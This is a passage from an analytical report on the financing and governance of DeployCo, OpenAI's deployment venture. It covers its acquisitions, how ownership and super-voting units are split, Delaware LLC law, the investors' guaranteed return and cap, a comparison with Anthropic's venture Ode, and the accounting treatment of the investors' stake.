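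Sellers can bargain for protection against most of these risks. They can ask for enough cash to cover the tax, a lower price per share, a right to sell the shares back to OpenAI after a set period, or a place in the next staff share sale. Each protection makes the deal less favorable to the buyer, and if sellers have a right to sell the shares back, OpenAI could eventually have to pay out the cash that DeployCo saved.

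### Buying a firm, buying its IP or taking a licence

The Financial Times wrote of acquiring "technology and intellectual property", which could mean several kinds of deal.

| Type of deal | What DeployCo receives | Who owns the technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the whole firm | The company, with its staff, contracts, IP and debts | The acquired firm, which DeployCo now owns |
| Buying only the IP | The patents, code or other rights listed in the contract | DeployCo |
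| Taking a licence | Permission to use the technology on agreed terms | The original owner |

Buying the whole firm makes sense when the technology is of little use without the people who built it. The buyer also takes on the firm's liabilities, such as lawsuits or unpaid tax. It may get less IP than it expects, because consulting firms often build software under contracts that make the client the owner, so it has to check which code the firm can reuse. Some clients may also have the right to end their contracts if the firm is sold.

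Buying only the IP avoids most of the firm's debts but usually requires more detailed paperwork. Under US law, for example, transferring a copyright requires a signed document. The staff stay with the seller unless DeployCo hires them, and code can be hard to maintain without the people who wrote it.

Licensing technology is usually cheaper and quicker than buying it. The licence terms determine whether DeployCo can alter the software, install it at client companies or share it with OpenAI. An exclusive licence can give DeployCo much of the commercial benefit of ownership, but DeployCo's rights end when the licence does. Licensors mostly want regular fees, so OpenAI shares are less suited to licensing, though a start-up might accept some as an advance payment.

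It also matters whether DeployCo or OpenAI makes the purchase. If DeployCo buys a piece of software, it owns that software even if it pays in OpenAI shares. The outside investors then have an indirect interest in the software, and OpenAI needs DeployCo's permission to put it into OpenAI products. If OpenAI buys the software, OpenAI owns it outright and DeployCo needs a licence. The two companies may have settled this in advance with a general licence, but no such agreement is public.

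### Tomoro and Northslope

Two firms have joined or agreed to join DeployCo since its launch. OpenAI announced the purchase of the first, the consulting firm Tomoro, at the launch in May. Tomoro's clients included the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. OpenAI expected Tomoro's roughly 150 staff and people on loan from OpenAI to form DeployCo's initial workforce.

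Accounts of who bought Tomoro differ. OpenAI's announcement named OpenAI as the buyer. So did three law firms: Cooley and Slaughter and May, which advised OpenAI, and Travers Smith, which advised Tomoro. But Axios wrote that DeployCo had already bought Tomoro. The lawyers are better placed to know, although "OpenAI" in a press notice can mean any company in the group.

If OpenAI was the legal buyer, it probably paid Tomoro's owners itself and then moved the firm into DeployCo, perhaps by selling it for part of the $4 billion or contributing it in exchange for more units. In that case, even if Tomoro's owners received OpenAI shares, the deal would not show that DeployCo had spent any of its own OpenAI shares.

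Neither the price nor the form of payment is public. Private Equity Wire, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the parties had not disclosed the financial terms. Travers Smith says it advised on Tomoro's share option schemes, which suggests that some employees had rights to Tomoro shares. A buyer has to deal with such rights whether it pays in cash or shares, so the schemes are little evidence of which was used.

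The Tomoro acquisition has probably closed. In May, OpenAI expected to complete it "in the coming months", once regulators approved it. Slaughter and May, which handled the UK competition and foreign investment reviews, later wrote in the past tense that the acquisition "brought" the 150 staff into DeployCo, but gave no closing date.

The second firm is Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, and here the buyer is clearer. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, which relied on information from OpenAI, reported on 8 July that DeployCo had agreed to buy Northslope. The terms were again undisclosed, and the deal still needed regulatory approval. Zhao Ying's summary of the Wall Street Journal report describes the acquisition as if it were complete, but it names OpenAI as the buyer and gives no closing date, so it is uncertain whether the deal has closed.

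Some coverage also exaggerated the size of Northslope. Axios wrote that the deal would expand DeployCo's team "to hundreds" of forward deployed engineers, a total that includes the people from Tomoro. Dina retold the story the same day but wrote that Northslope itself added hundreds. Dina also wrote that OpenAI had supplied the $4 billion for acquisitions, though the outside investors provided that money.

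Both firms mainly offer skilled staff, so neither purchase closely matches the deals for technology and IP that the Financial Times described. Public reports up to early December mention no third acquisition by DeployCo. OpenAI announced on 4 November that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code, but it is buying the company directly for Codex, its coding product, rather than through DeployCo.

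### OpenAI's earlier purchases in shares

OpenAI has paid for acquisitions in shares before, so some founders are willing to accept them. One example is Torch, a year-old app that combines a user's health records from different providers. Mandaro reported in *OpenAI Agrees to Buy AI Healthcare App For About $100 Million* that OpenAI would pay about $100 million in equity, according to a person with direct knowledge. A second person said that $60 million was due immediately and the rest would be equity to retain employees. Press reports in 2025 also described OpenAI's much larger purchases of the hardware start-up io Products and the product-testing firm Statsig as all-share deals.

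OpenAI can issue new shares for each purchase, while DeployCo has only the shares OpenAI gives it. At the spring valuation, five deals the size of Torch would have used up the first $500 million.

The split in the Torch payment would also suit the kind of firm DeployCo has bought so far. When a buyer pays a consulting firm's owners in full on the first day, the engineers can leave soon afterwards and take most of the firm's value with them. The second source's figures imply that 40 per cent of Torch's price consists of shares that staff receive only by staying, so anyone who left early would give up shares. Cash bonuses can also encourage staff to stay, but shares give the engineers a reason to care how well OpenAI does while they wait.

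## How ownership and votes are divided

OpenAI has confirmed that it owns most of DeployCo but has given no percentage, so the reported valuation is the best guide to the split. If DeployCo was worth $10 billion before the outside investors added $4 billion, they own 4/14 of the company, or 28.6 per cent. OpenAI owns at most the other 71.4 per cent, and less if DeployCo's staff also hold units.

### How the split depends on the valuation

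The Financial Times wrote that the venture "will be valued at $10bn as part of a funding round", which could also mean that $10 billion was the value after the investment. If so, outside investors own 40 per cent and OpenAI owns at most 60 per cent.

The other evidence favours the pre-money reading, which Reuters, Bloomberg and Axios all gave. Their reports may share some unnamed sources, but none clearly contradicts the others.

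It is less certain whether the $10 billion already includes OpenAI's share contribution. Axios' total of $14 billion suggests it does, since counting the $500 million separately would make $14.5 billion. This is weak evidence, though, because the $14 billion is a rounded headline figure.

| Assumption | Outside investors | OpenAI and any staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion is pre-money and includes the share contribution | 28.6% | 71.4% |
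| $10 billion is pre-money and the share contribution is extra | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| $10 billion is post-money | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| As in the first row, after OpenAI adds $1 billion at the launch price | 26.7% | 73.3% |

OpenAI said the outside investment was "more than" $4 billion. Under the first row's assumptions, each $100 million above that would raise the investors' share by about half a percentage point.

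A staff stake could matter more. Technology companies often reserve 10 per cent or more of their ownership for employees, though no public report mentions such a reserve at DeployCo. If a 10 per cent reserve came entirely out of OpenAI's share, OpenAI would keep 61.4 per cent on the pre-money reading. On the post-money reading it would keep exactly half, so a reserve that large would contradict OpenAI's statement that it owns most of DeployCo.

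These percentages do not show how the owners will divide DeployCo's profits. The outside investors' returns are both guaranteed and capped, so their share of the profits could be well above or below 28.6 per cent.

### What OpenAI gave for its stake

At the launch price, which values DeployCo at $14 billion, OpenAI's $500 million share contribution would buy only 3.6 per cent of the company. OpenAI's stake is worth as much as $10 billion at that price, 20 times the contribution. If the parties had divided the units strictly by the cash and shares each side put in, OpenAI would own 11.1 per cent. Even if OpenAI had contributed the full $1.5 billion, it would own only 27.3 per cent on that basis.

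The parties must therefore have credited OpenAI with something else, worth about $9.5 billion if the valuation is pre-money or $5.5 billion if it is post-money. No public document identifies it, so any account of it is inference.

Staff are probably part of OpenAI's contribution. Before the launch, Brad Lightcap had overseen the hiring of dozens of forward deployed engineers, and OpenAI agreed to lend DeployCo more people. Zhao Ying reports that Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, had spent four years leading an OpenAI team of more than 100 such engineers. But staff alone can't account for the contribution's value. If OpenAI had supplied 200 engineers, each would have to be worth $47.5 million, even though any of them could resign.

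Access to OpenAI's models and plans is probably worth more. OpenAI says DeployCo's engineers will be able to build for "where OpenAI's frontier capabilities are headed", which an independent consulting firm could not easily promise. This access would be a substantial asset if the contract gave DeployCo a long-term right to see new models early, but it would be worth much less if OpenAI could withdraw it at any time.

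DeployCo also benefits from OpenAI's name and introductions to OpenAI's customers. More than a million businesses have adopted OpenAI's products, and Zhao Ying reports that DeployCo will give priority to companies that have long worked with OpenAI. A new consulting firm would normally spend years and a lot of money finding such clients.

The $10 billion may also overstate what OpenAI's stake is worth. A headline valuation applies the price new investors pay for their units to every unit, even if the new investors' units have better terms. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 US start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion. After accounting for differences between share classes, they estimated that the reported valuations averaged 48 per cent above fair value.

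DeployCo's outside investors reportedly hold preferred equity with a guaranteed return, so their units could easily be worth more than OpenAI's. The cap on their return lowers the value of their units, because OpenAI keeps the gains above it. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger without knowing the level of the cap. Both terms also make the investors' gain depend less on their exact percentage, so they had less reason than investors in ordinary equity to resist a high headline valuation.

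### How super-voting units work

The Financial Times' source said that OpenAI would have super-voting units but gave no number of votes. The effect of any number is easy to calculate. Suppose OpenAI owns a fraction *f* of the units and each of its units carries *k* votes, while everyone else's units carry one vote. For every *kf* votes that OpenAI has, the other owners have 1 − *f*, so OpenAI's share of the vote is:

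*kf* ÷ (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

OpenAI has a majority if *kf* is larger than 1 − *f*, which means that *f* must be above 1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

If every unit carries one vote, OpenAI's share of the vote equals its ownership, and it needs more than 50 per cent of the units for a majority. If OpenAI's units carry ten votes each and all other units carry one, it needs more than about 9.1 per cent. Ten is an illustrative number, chosen because Alphabet and Meta both have a class of shares with ten votes each.

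| OpenAI's ownership | Share of votes at one vote per unit | Share of votes at ten votes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 52.6% |
| 9% | 9% | 49.7% |

At launch, OpenAI would have won any simple-majority vote without its extra votes. They could matter if the contract requires a larger majority for some decisions, such as selling the company. With one vote per unit, OpenAI's 71.4 per cent stake would meet a two-thirds requirement but not a three-quarters one. Raising that to 1.2 votes per unit would be enough to give it exactly three-quarters of the vote. If OpenAI owned only 60 per cent, with one vote per unit, it could meet neither requirement alone.

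### Why a majority owner would want extra votes

Having ten votes per unit would mainly benefit OpenAI later, when DeployCo issues more units and OpenAI's percentage ownership falls. If DeployCo sold new units at the launch price and OpenAI bought none, OpenAI's ownership would fall to exactly half once DeployCo had raised another $6 billion on the pre-money reading, or $2 billion on the post-money reading. OpenAI would keep a majority of the votes until DeployCo had raised $96 billion on the pre-money reading, or $56 billion on the post-money reading.

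DeployCo could also issue new units to staff or to the owners of firms it buys. The next table shows a hypothetical sequence of events, all at the launch price, in which every new unit carries one vote.

| Event | OpenAI's ownership and votes at one vote per unit | OpenAI's votes at ten votes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| DeployCo raises another $4 billion | 55.6% | 92.6% |
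| Staff receive 10 per cent of the enlarged company | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| DeployCo pays for $1 billion of acquisitions in units | 47.6% | 90.1% |

None of these events is extreme for a fast-growing company. DeployCo can raise the same money by issuing fewer units if its value rises, so OpenAI's ownership would fall more slowly. Paying for acquisitions with OpenAI shares instead of DeployCo units avoids diluting OpenAI's stake in DeployCo.

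Super-voting units let OpenAI keep control of DeployCo while other investors pay for its growth. Without extra votes, a majority owner could protect its control by limiting how many units DeployCo issues or by buying enough of them itself. But limiting them could leave DeployCo short of money, and buying them would use OpenAI's cash or shares.

OpenAI could also use the extra votes to sell part of its stake without giving up control. Companies with unequal votes often limit this by converting super-voting shares into ordinary ones when the holder sells them. Under such a rule, the units OpenAI sold would lose their extra votes, but OpenAI could still outvote the other holders with the units it kept. At ten votes per unit, it could cut its stake from 71.4 per cent to 10 per cent and keep a narrow majority of the votes.

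### What Delaware law lets the contract do

Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act leaves most of these choices to the owners, whom it calls members. Under Section 18-302, their contract can create classes of members with different rights and give some members no vote. It can also count votes by person, by financial interest, by class or on "any other basis", so ten or even a thousand votes per unit would be lawful.

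A contract can also fix a class's percentage of the vote directly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a version of this at a Delaware corporation, where the co-founders' company receives a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. That percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares Anthropic later issues. If OpenAI has a similar right in DeployCo, the formula above does not apply, and new units cannot reduce its share of the vote.

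If the contract doesn't specify who has control, section 18-402 gives it to the members who own more than half of the interest in profits. That default would suit DeployCo badly because the outside investors' guaranteed return might entitle them to most of the early profits, which could make it hard to establish who holds the majority. OpenAI therefore had good reason to write its control into the contract even though it owns most of the units.

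Control need not depend on the members' votes, because the Act lets the contract name a person or another company as manager and leave nearly every decision to that manager. The Financial Times described Lightcap as currently managing DeployCo, but this may refer to his job rather than the legal position of manager. OpenAI itself could be the manager, or it could have the sole right to appoint a board.

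OpenAI's nonprofit controls OpenAI in a similar way. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the for-profit company as long as it holds a special class of stock. It owned about 26 per cent of OpenAI when the company reorganised in October 2025. Multiplying that by OpenAI's 71.4 per cent of DeployCo gives the nonprofit an indirect interest of about 19 per cent in DeployCo, though later funding rounds have probably reduced it. The nonprofit still controls DeployCo through OpenAI.

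By default, those who manage an LLC owe fiduciary duties to the other members, which means they must act with care and put the LLC's interests ahead of their own. Section 18-1101 allows the LLC's contract to expand, restrict or eliminate these duties. A Delaware corporation has much less freedom to excuse its directors from the duty of loyalty.

The contract cannot remove the "implied contractual covenant of good faith and fair dealing", but courts apply it narrowly. They use it to fill gaps the parties did not foresee with terms the parties would probably have agreed to. A judge cannot use it to rewrite a harsh term that a sophisticated investor accepted.

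A contract's wording can decide a case, as it did in *Gatz Properties v. Auriga Capital*. William Gatz managed an LLC that held a long lease on a golf course, and his family controlled most of the votes. He turned away a potential buyer and later bought the business himself at a poorly run auction. In 2012 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld damages for the minority members because their contract required the company's dealings with its manager's affiliates to be on fair terms. If the contract had clearly removed that protection and the manager's ordinary duties, the minority would have had a much weaker claim.

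DeployCo's investors had experienced lawyers and may have negotiated a similar clause, or they may have accepted weaker duties in exchange for the guaranteed return. Neither can be checked without the contract. Which duties apply matters most where OpenAI's interests differ from DeployCo's.

### Board seats and vetoes

An LLC has a board only if its members create one. Reuters' sources expected the four lead firms to get board seats, but according to the LexisNexis copy of the article, nobody had made a final decision and the plans could change. Vinn and Hu reported that many of the smaller investors were likely to have neither seats nor lead roles. If only the four lead firms got seats, 15 of the 19 outside investors have no seat of their own.

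Each director usually has one vote, no matter how many units the owner who appointed them holds. Super-voting units therefore affect a board only by influencing who sits on it. If the four lead firms each appoint one director, OpenAI needs five directors to outvote them, or fewer if its directors have more than one vote each, which Delaware law permits. OpenAI's number of seats is not public.

A minority of board seats still has some value. Directors see budgets, contracts and financial results before other investors do, and they can object to a plan while there is time to change it. Some private equity investors, who were sceptical of such ventures in general, told Vinn and Hu that any meaningful gain from them would probably depend on board seats or other terms available only to lead partners. This helps explain why the lead firms would ask for seats even if OpenAI could outvote them.

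Veto rights restrain a controlling owner more directly. Venture capital contracts commonly require the preferred investors' separate consent before a company can do any of the following:

- change the terms of their units
- issue units that rank ahead of theirs
- sell or close the business
- borrow more than a set amount

Because the preferred investors vote as a separate class, the controlling owner's extra votes do not count in that vote. For example, suppose OpenAI wanted to sell DeployCo, and the contract required approval in a vote of all members and from a majority of the preferred units. With ten votes per unit, OpenAI would have 96.2 per cent of the first vote. Investors with just over half of the preferred units, or about 14.3 per cent of DeployCo, could still block the sale. TPG could do so alone if it had supplied more than half of the $4 billion, but the amount each firm invested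 is not public.

A requirement for a large overall majority would protect the investors much less. With ten votes per OpenAI unit, the outside investors together would have only 3.8 per cent of the votes, too few to block even a decision that required 95 per cent approval.

OpenAI's claim to control DeployCo is a clue to which vetoes the investors have. US accounting rules distinguish protective rights, such as a veto over selling the company, from participating rights, such as a veto over the annual budget or the choice of managers. A majority owner can have control under these rules even if other investors have protective rights, but strong participating rights would usually prevent it. If OpenAI used the word "controlled" in this sense, the investors probably cannot block DeployCo's ordinary business decisions, though a press release may use the word more loosely.

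The lead firms also have influence that does not depend on votes, because the companies they own are potential customers. If the firms disliked how OpenAI ran DeployCo, they could be slow to recommend it to those companies. But they have reportedly committed their money for five years, so they cannot easily threaten to withdraw it.

### Anthropic's minority stake in its own venture

Anthropic chose a different structure for its competing venture, announced on 4 May 2026, a week before DeployCo launched. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* reports that investors seeded the venture with $1.5 billion, which was effectively its valuation. Anthropic is a minority shareholder, on a par with lead investors such as the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman.

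Khushi, summarising a Wall Street Journal article for Reuters, wrote that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each invest about $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. If ownership is proportional to investment, the first three would each own 20 per cent and Goldman Sachs 10 per cent. The other backers, including Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, GIC and Sequoia Capital, would share the remaining 30 per cent.

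| | DeployCo | Anthropic's venture |
|---|---|---|
| Money from outside investors | About $4 billion | About $1.2 billion, by subtraction |
| Reported contribution by the AI company | $500 million in its own shares | About $300 million |
| Value at launch, including the investment | About $14 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| AI company's ownership | At most about 71% | About 20% |
| Extra votes for the AI company | Reported | None reported |

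The two valuations differ partly because the parties valued the AI companies' other contributions differently. Anthropic also supplies staff, knowledge of its models and a well-known name, but its venture's valuation equals the money invested and so assigns no value to these. Anthropic therefore seems to have paid the same price for its stake as the other lead investors. OpenAI received most of its stake for contributions other than the $500 million in shares. According to Vinn and Hu's sources, investors in OpenAI's venture got a guaranteed return, unlike those in Anthropic's.

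Anthropic's partners could outvote it if every unit carries one vote. With 20 per cent of the ownership, Anthropic would need more than four votes per unit to have a majority of the votes. Like OpenAI, it could instead have undisclosed protections, such as a veto over the use of its name.

The companies also describe their ventures differently. Anthropic (2026) called its venture "a standalone entity", with Anthropic engineering staff working inside the team. OpenAI called DeployCo both "a standalone business unit" and "an extension of OpenAI". Anthropic's venture was named Ode in July. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* that it uses Anthropic's Claude models where it can and competitors' models otherwise. An AI company that owns only a fifth of a venture may find it hard to insist on its own models. But ownership may not be the reason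 for the policy, since a controlling owner might also allow competitors' models if clients demanded them.

### The case for and against unequal votes

Supporters of unequal voting rights argue that such rights let the people who understand a business best pursue plans that take years to pay off, because investors who want quick profits cannot replace the managers or force a sale after a few bad quarters. This argument has some force for DeployCo, which has to hire expensive engineers before it knows how many clients will pay for them. DeployCo also depends on OpenAI's models, so a dispute over control could interrupt its main source of technology.

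Critics reply that extra votes let an owner control decisions while bearing less of their financial consequences. Suppose a decision would cost DeployCo $100 million but earn OpenAI $50 million elsewhere. If OpenAI owns 71.4 per cent of DeployCo, it bears $71.4 million of the cost and loses $21.4 million overall. If its ownership has fallen to 20 per cent, it bears only $20 million and gains $30 million overall, while the other owners lose $80 million. With ten votes per unit, OpenAI would still have 71.4 per cent of the votes and could approve the decision. The guaranteed return might shift some of the loss back to OpenAI.

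Research on US listed companies supports part of this criticism. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compared companies with two classes of shares. Companies tended to be worth more when insiders had larger claims on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. When the researchers tried to rule out the possibility that a company's value had influenced its share structure, the estimated effect was similar in size but the statistical evidence was weaker.

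In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Masulis, Wang and Xie found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. Investors also placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the companies held. The findings on cash and acquisitions are relevant to DeployCo, which began with about $4 billion and plans to buy other firms.

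The effect may also change as a company ages. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with two classes of shares tended to have higher valuations than similar companies when they first went public, but the advantage faded within about a decade. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US pension funds and other shareholders, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. It is not known whether OpenAI's extra votes in DeployCo expire.

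These studies may overstate the risk to DeployCo's investors. They mostly concern companies controlled by founders or families, where thousands of outside shareholders have little chance to negotiate. DeployCo has 19 professional investors who could ask for vetoes, board seats and a guaranteed return before they invested. OpenAI also still owns most of DeployCo. With ten votes per unit, the gap between its share of the votes and its ownership would have been about 25 percentage points at launch, and would widen to 51 points if its ownership fell to 20 per cent.

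## What the outside investors receive

The outside investors supplied about $4 billion and own perhaps 28.6 per cent of DeployCo, but OpenAI can outvote them. According to press reports, they have a claim that ranks ahead of OpenAI's, a guaranteed return of 17.5 per cent a year, a right to leave after five years and early access to new models. In exchange they accepted a cap on their gains. OpenAI did not mention any of these terms in its launch announcement.

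### A claim that ranks ahead of OpenAI's

A company that is sold pays its debts first, then holders of preferred equity, then holders of ordinary equity. Suppose DeployCo had no debts and sold for $5 billion. The outside investors would receive $1.43 billion from an ordinary 28.6 per cent stake, but $4 billion from a preferred claim to their original investment, which would leave $1 billion for OpenAI.

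Preferred equity comes in two main forms. Holders of non-participating units choose between their preferred claim and an ordinary share of the whole company, while holders of participating units take the preferred claim and then a share of the remainder. None of the press reports specifies which form DeployCo uses.

It is also unclear whether all 19 firms have the same terms. Vinn and Hu's sources spoke of "seniority over other joint venture partners", which could mean priority over OpenAI alone or over the smaller investors too. Those sources were describing an offer to private equity firms, but DeployCo's backers also include banks and consultancies. Axios later wrote only that "investors" have the guarantee.

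### What 17.5 per cent comes to

The Financial Times reported that the return is annual and the investment lasts five years. If the return compounds, so that each year's gain also earns 17.5 per cent, the investors are owed $4 billion × 1.175⁵, or $8.96 billion. Without compounding, they are owed $4 billion plus five payments of $700 million, or $7.5 billion. Which method applies is unclear from public reports.

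Axios wrote more loosely that backers can leave after five years "with a 17.5% gain". Taken literally, that could mean 17.5 per cent in total.

| Reading of the guarantee | Owed after five years | Equivalent compound return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 per cent a year, compounded | $8.96 billion | 17.5% |
| 17.5 per cent a year, not compounded, all paid at the end | $7.5 billion | 13.4% |
| 17.5 per cent in total | $4.7 billion | 3.3% |

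The last reading is unlikely. Vinn and Hu described the rate as significantly higher than preferred equity typically pays, and the Financial Times called it roughly the minimum a private equity fund might aim for. Neither description fits 3.3 per cent a year. Private equity firms usually quote compound annual returns, which slightly favours the first reading.

DeployCo could also pay the $700 million in cash every year and return the $4 billion at the end. The investors would again receive $7.5 billion, but they would earn 17.5 per cent a year because they would get much of the money sooner. The annual payments would total $3.5 billion over five years, a heavy burden for a new company that needs cash for engineers and acquisitions.

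The total also depends on when the investors pay. The Next Web wrote that they are putting in the $4 billion over the five years, which suggests instalments. If half arrived at launch and the other half one year later, the compounded guarantee would come to $8.29 billion in May 2031.

### Who gets what in 2031

The next table shows how DeployCo's value in May 2031 would affect each side. It assumes that:

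- the investors paid exactly $4 billion at launch and receive nothing before May 2031
- the guaranteed return compounds and covers all 19 firms
- the investors receive their preferred claim or 28.6 per cent of DeployCo's value, whichever is larger, and the return cap is too high to matter
- DeployCo has no debts, and OpenAI owns all the other units
- OpenAI itself is the guarantor and can pay any shortfall

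| DeployCo's value | Investors receive from DeployCo | OpenAI pays them | Investors' total | OpenAI's stake, minus its payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $3.96 billion | $8.96 billion | –$3.96 billion |
| $14 billion | $8.96 billion | Nothing | $8.96 billion | $5.04 billion |
| $40 billion | $11.43 billion | Nothing | $11.43 billion | $28.57 billion |

If DeployCo is still worth $14 billion in 2031, the guarantee cuts the value of OpenAI's stake from $10 billion to $5.04 billion. DeployCo's value would have to grow by about 6.3 per cent a year, to $18.96 billion, for OpenAI's stake to keep its launch value. OpenAI would have to cover a shortfall only if DeployCo lost more than 36 per cent of its launch value.

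The investors do better with an ordinary 28.6 per cent share only if DeployCo is worth more than about $31 billion, since 28.6 per cent of that is $8.96 billion. Below that value, they receive the same amount however well or badly DeployCo does. If the return doesn't compound, the threshold is about $26 billion.

Participating units would pay the investors much more. The investors would receive $8.96 billion and then 28.6 per cent of the remainder, for a total of $10.4 billion if DeployCo were worth $14 billion and $17.83 billion if it were worth $40 billion.

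### Who would cover a shortfall

The $5 billion case assumes that OpenAI is the guarantor. The Financial Times and Axios both named OpenAI as the guarantor, but Vinn and Hu's phrase, "preferred equity stakes with a guaranteed minimum return", could describe a promise by DeployCo alone. If so, the investors would receive only the $5 billion, a return of 4.6 per cent a year, and OpenAI would owe them nothing. Delaware law also bars an LLC from paying its owners if that would leave it with debts larger than its assets, so a promise from DeployCo alone would be least reliable if the company did badly.

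If OpenAI is the guarantor, it would have to cover the $3.96 billion shortfall, which is about eight times the $500 million of OpenAI shares it reportedly contributed. OpenAI would have to be worth about $6.7 trillion for those shares to equal the shortfall, assuming it issues no new shares.

The Financial Times mentioned only one use for the shares, which was acquisitions. No report describes them as security for the guarantee, meaning property the investors could seize if OpenAI failed to pay. The investors have an indirect claim on any shares DeployCo still owns, because their preferred claim covers all of its assets. But the $5 billion valuation already includes those shares, so they cannot also reduce the shortfall.

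OpenAI's shares would also be poor security, because they would lose value in the same crisis that made OpenAI unable to pay. DeployCo has a similar weakness because it relies on OpenAI's models, so it could fail at the same time as OpenAI, its loss-making guarantor, was short of money.

OpenAI might be allowed to pay a shortfall in new shares instead of cash. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $3.96 billion would be about 0.32 per cent of the company.

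### The cap on gains

Axios reported the return cap in May without giving its level. If *V* is DeployCo's value in 2031 and *C* is the most the investors can receive, then under the assumptions above they get:

the smaller of *C* and [the larger of $8.96 billion and 0.286 × *V*]

With a cap of 20 per cent a year, the outside investors would receive at most $9.95 billion, which they would reach when DeployCo was worth about $35 billion. Their payment would therefore rise with DeployCo's value only between $31 billion and $35 billion. A cap of 25 per cent a year would raise their maximum to $12.21 billion and the top of that range to about $43 billion. Without a cap, they would receive $28.57 billion if DeployCo became worth $100 billion.

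In April a person with knowledge of the plans told the Financial Times that 17.5 per cent was "a floor" and that "we expect it to be much higher". That implies a cap well above 17.5 per cent, unless the parties added or lowered the cap later. It also implies fast growth. The investors would earn 30 per cent a year from an ordinary 28.6 per cent share only if DeployCo were worth about $52 billion in 2031, nearly four times its launch value.

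The guarantee helps the investors most when DeployCo does badly or only moderately well. The Next Web argued that if DeployCo succeeds spectacularly, they will capture more of the gains than under a more traditional structure. That would be true if they held participating units with a high cap. With non-participating units, they would get no more than ordinary owners if DeployCo did that well, and less once they reached the cap.

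### Leaving after five years

The person who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI would get "patient capital, locked up for five years", so the investors cannot demand their money back early. According to Axios, they may leave with the guaranteed gain once the five years are over. Counting from the launch, that would be in May 2031.

Someone will have to raise the cash at that point, even if DeployCo has done well. A services business worth $14 billion might hold only a small part of that in cash. DeployCo could borrow the rest, sell new units, list on a stock exchange or find a buyer. OpenAI could instead pay $8.96 billion for the investors' units and own all of DeployCo. Their 28.6 per cent stake would be worth more than that price only if DeployCo were worth more than $31 billion, but the guarantee would probably leave OpenAI little choice.

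The reports do not cover what happens to investors who stay beyond five years. If the guaranteed return stopped then, most of them would have a strong reason to leave immediately unless DeployCo was growing quickly. If it continued, their claim would grow by another $1.57 billion in the sixth year.

### Early access to models

Accounts of the early access differ slightly. LexisNexis' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*, a copy of the first Reuters report, describes early access to OpenAI's "enterprise tools" and influence over how the firms' own companies use the technology. A week later, three sources told Vinn and Hu that OpenAI was offering early access to its newest models. The length of the head start is not public, and a few days would be worth much less than several months.

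The benefit would mostly go to the businesses that the private equity firms own. If a software company can redesign its product around a new model before competitors see the model, the firm that owns the company may eventually sell it for more. The firm would earn this gain on top of its return from DeployCo, and the cap would presumably not apply to the gain.

Axios suggested that private equity firms also had a defensive motive, because they know they lack AI expertise and DeployCo gives them closer access to it. The three consultancies among the investors might learn about OpenAI's plans and pass on what they learn to clients. On Axios's more cynical reading, the consultancies are helping to fund a competitor that could replace them.

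### Equity or debt

If DeployCo is worth less than about $31 billion, the investors' money works much like a five-year loan to OpenAI at 17.5 per cent, with all the interest due at the end. The Next Web compared the stake to something a credit fund would buy, and warned that regulators might eventually look into it if people came to see it as "quasi-debt". It differs from a loan mainly in that the investors can earn more than the fixed return if DeployCo does very well, and some of them may sit on its board. Their claim on DeployCo also ranks behind those of its lenders, although OpenAI's guarantee makes up for much of that.

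The investors' stake could count as either debt or equity under US accounting rules. Outsiders' ownership of a subsidiary is normally equity in the parent's consolidated accounts, but this can change if the parent may have to buy them out. The investors' exit right resembles a put option, a right to sell at a set price. OpenAI might also have a call option, a right to buy, though nobody has reported one.

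Deloitte's *7.1 Certain Transactions Involving Noncontrolling Interests* explains when a put and a call together turn an outside investor's stake into borrowing. The parent must own most of the subsidiary's common stock and consolidate it. Both options must be part of the stake, apply on the same date and have the same or nearly the same fixed price. The investor will then sell if the stake is worth less than that price, and the parent will buy if it is worth more. The parent therefore has all the gains and losses from the start, while the investor just earns a fixed return.

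If DeployCo met these conditions, OpenAI would report the investors' $4 billion as a liability and their return as interest. With compounding, the interest would rise from $700 million in the first year to $1.33 billion in the fifth, and would total $4.96 billion over the five years.

Whether the rule applies could depend on the level of the cap. If OpenAI could buy the investors out at a capped price only slightly above the guaranteed one, the two prices might be close enough for the rule to apply. It would probably not apply if the investors could choose a share of DeployCo's value up to a much higher cap, because the price would then depend on how well the business did.

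A put option without a matching call would lead to a different result. Companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules must classify equity that holders can redeem for cash as "temporary equity", outside permanent equity. Deloitte's *9.4 Classification* explains that this applies even if the chance of redemption is remote. Deloitte's *9.3 Scope — Instruments* confirms that the rule covers outsiders' stakes in subsidiaries. It would matter to OpenAI when it published accounts for a stock market listing.

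Under the general method in Deloitte's *9.5 Measurement*, a company can gradually raise the recorded value of such equity to the redemption price. It deducts the increases from retained earnings instead of reporting them as interest, although some special rules apply to outsiders' stakes in subsidiaries. OpenAI could therefore report much higher profits than if the stake counted as debt, while owing the investors the same $8.96 billion.

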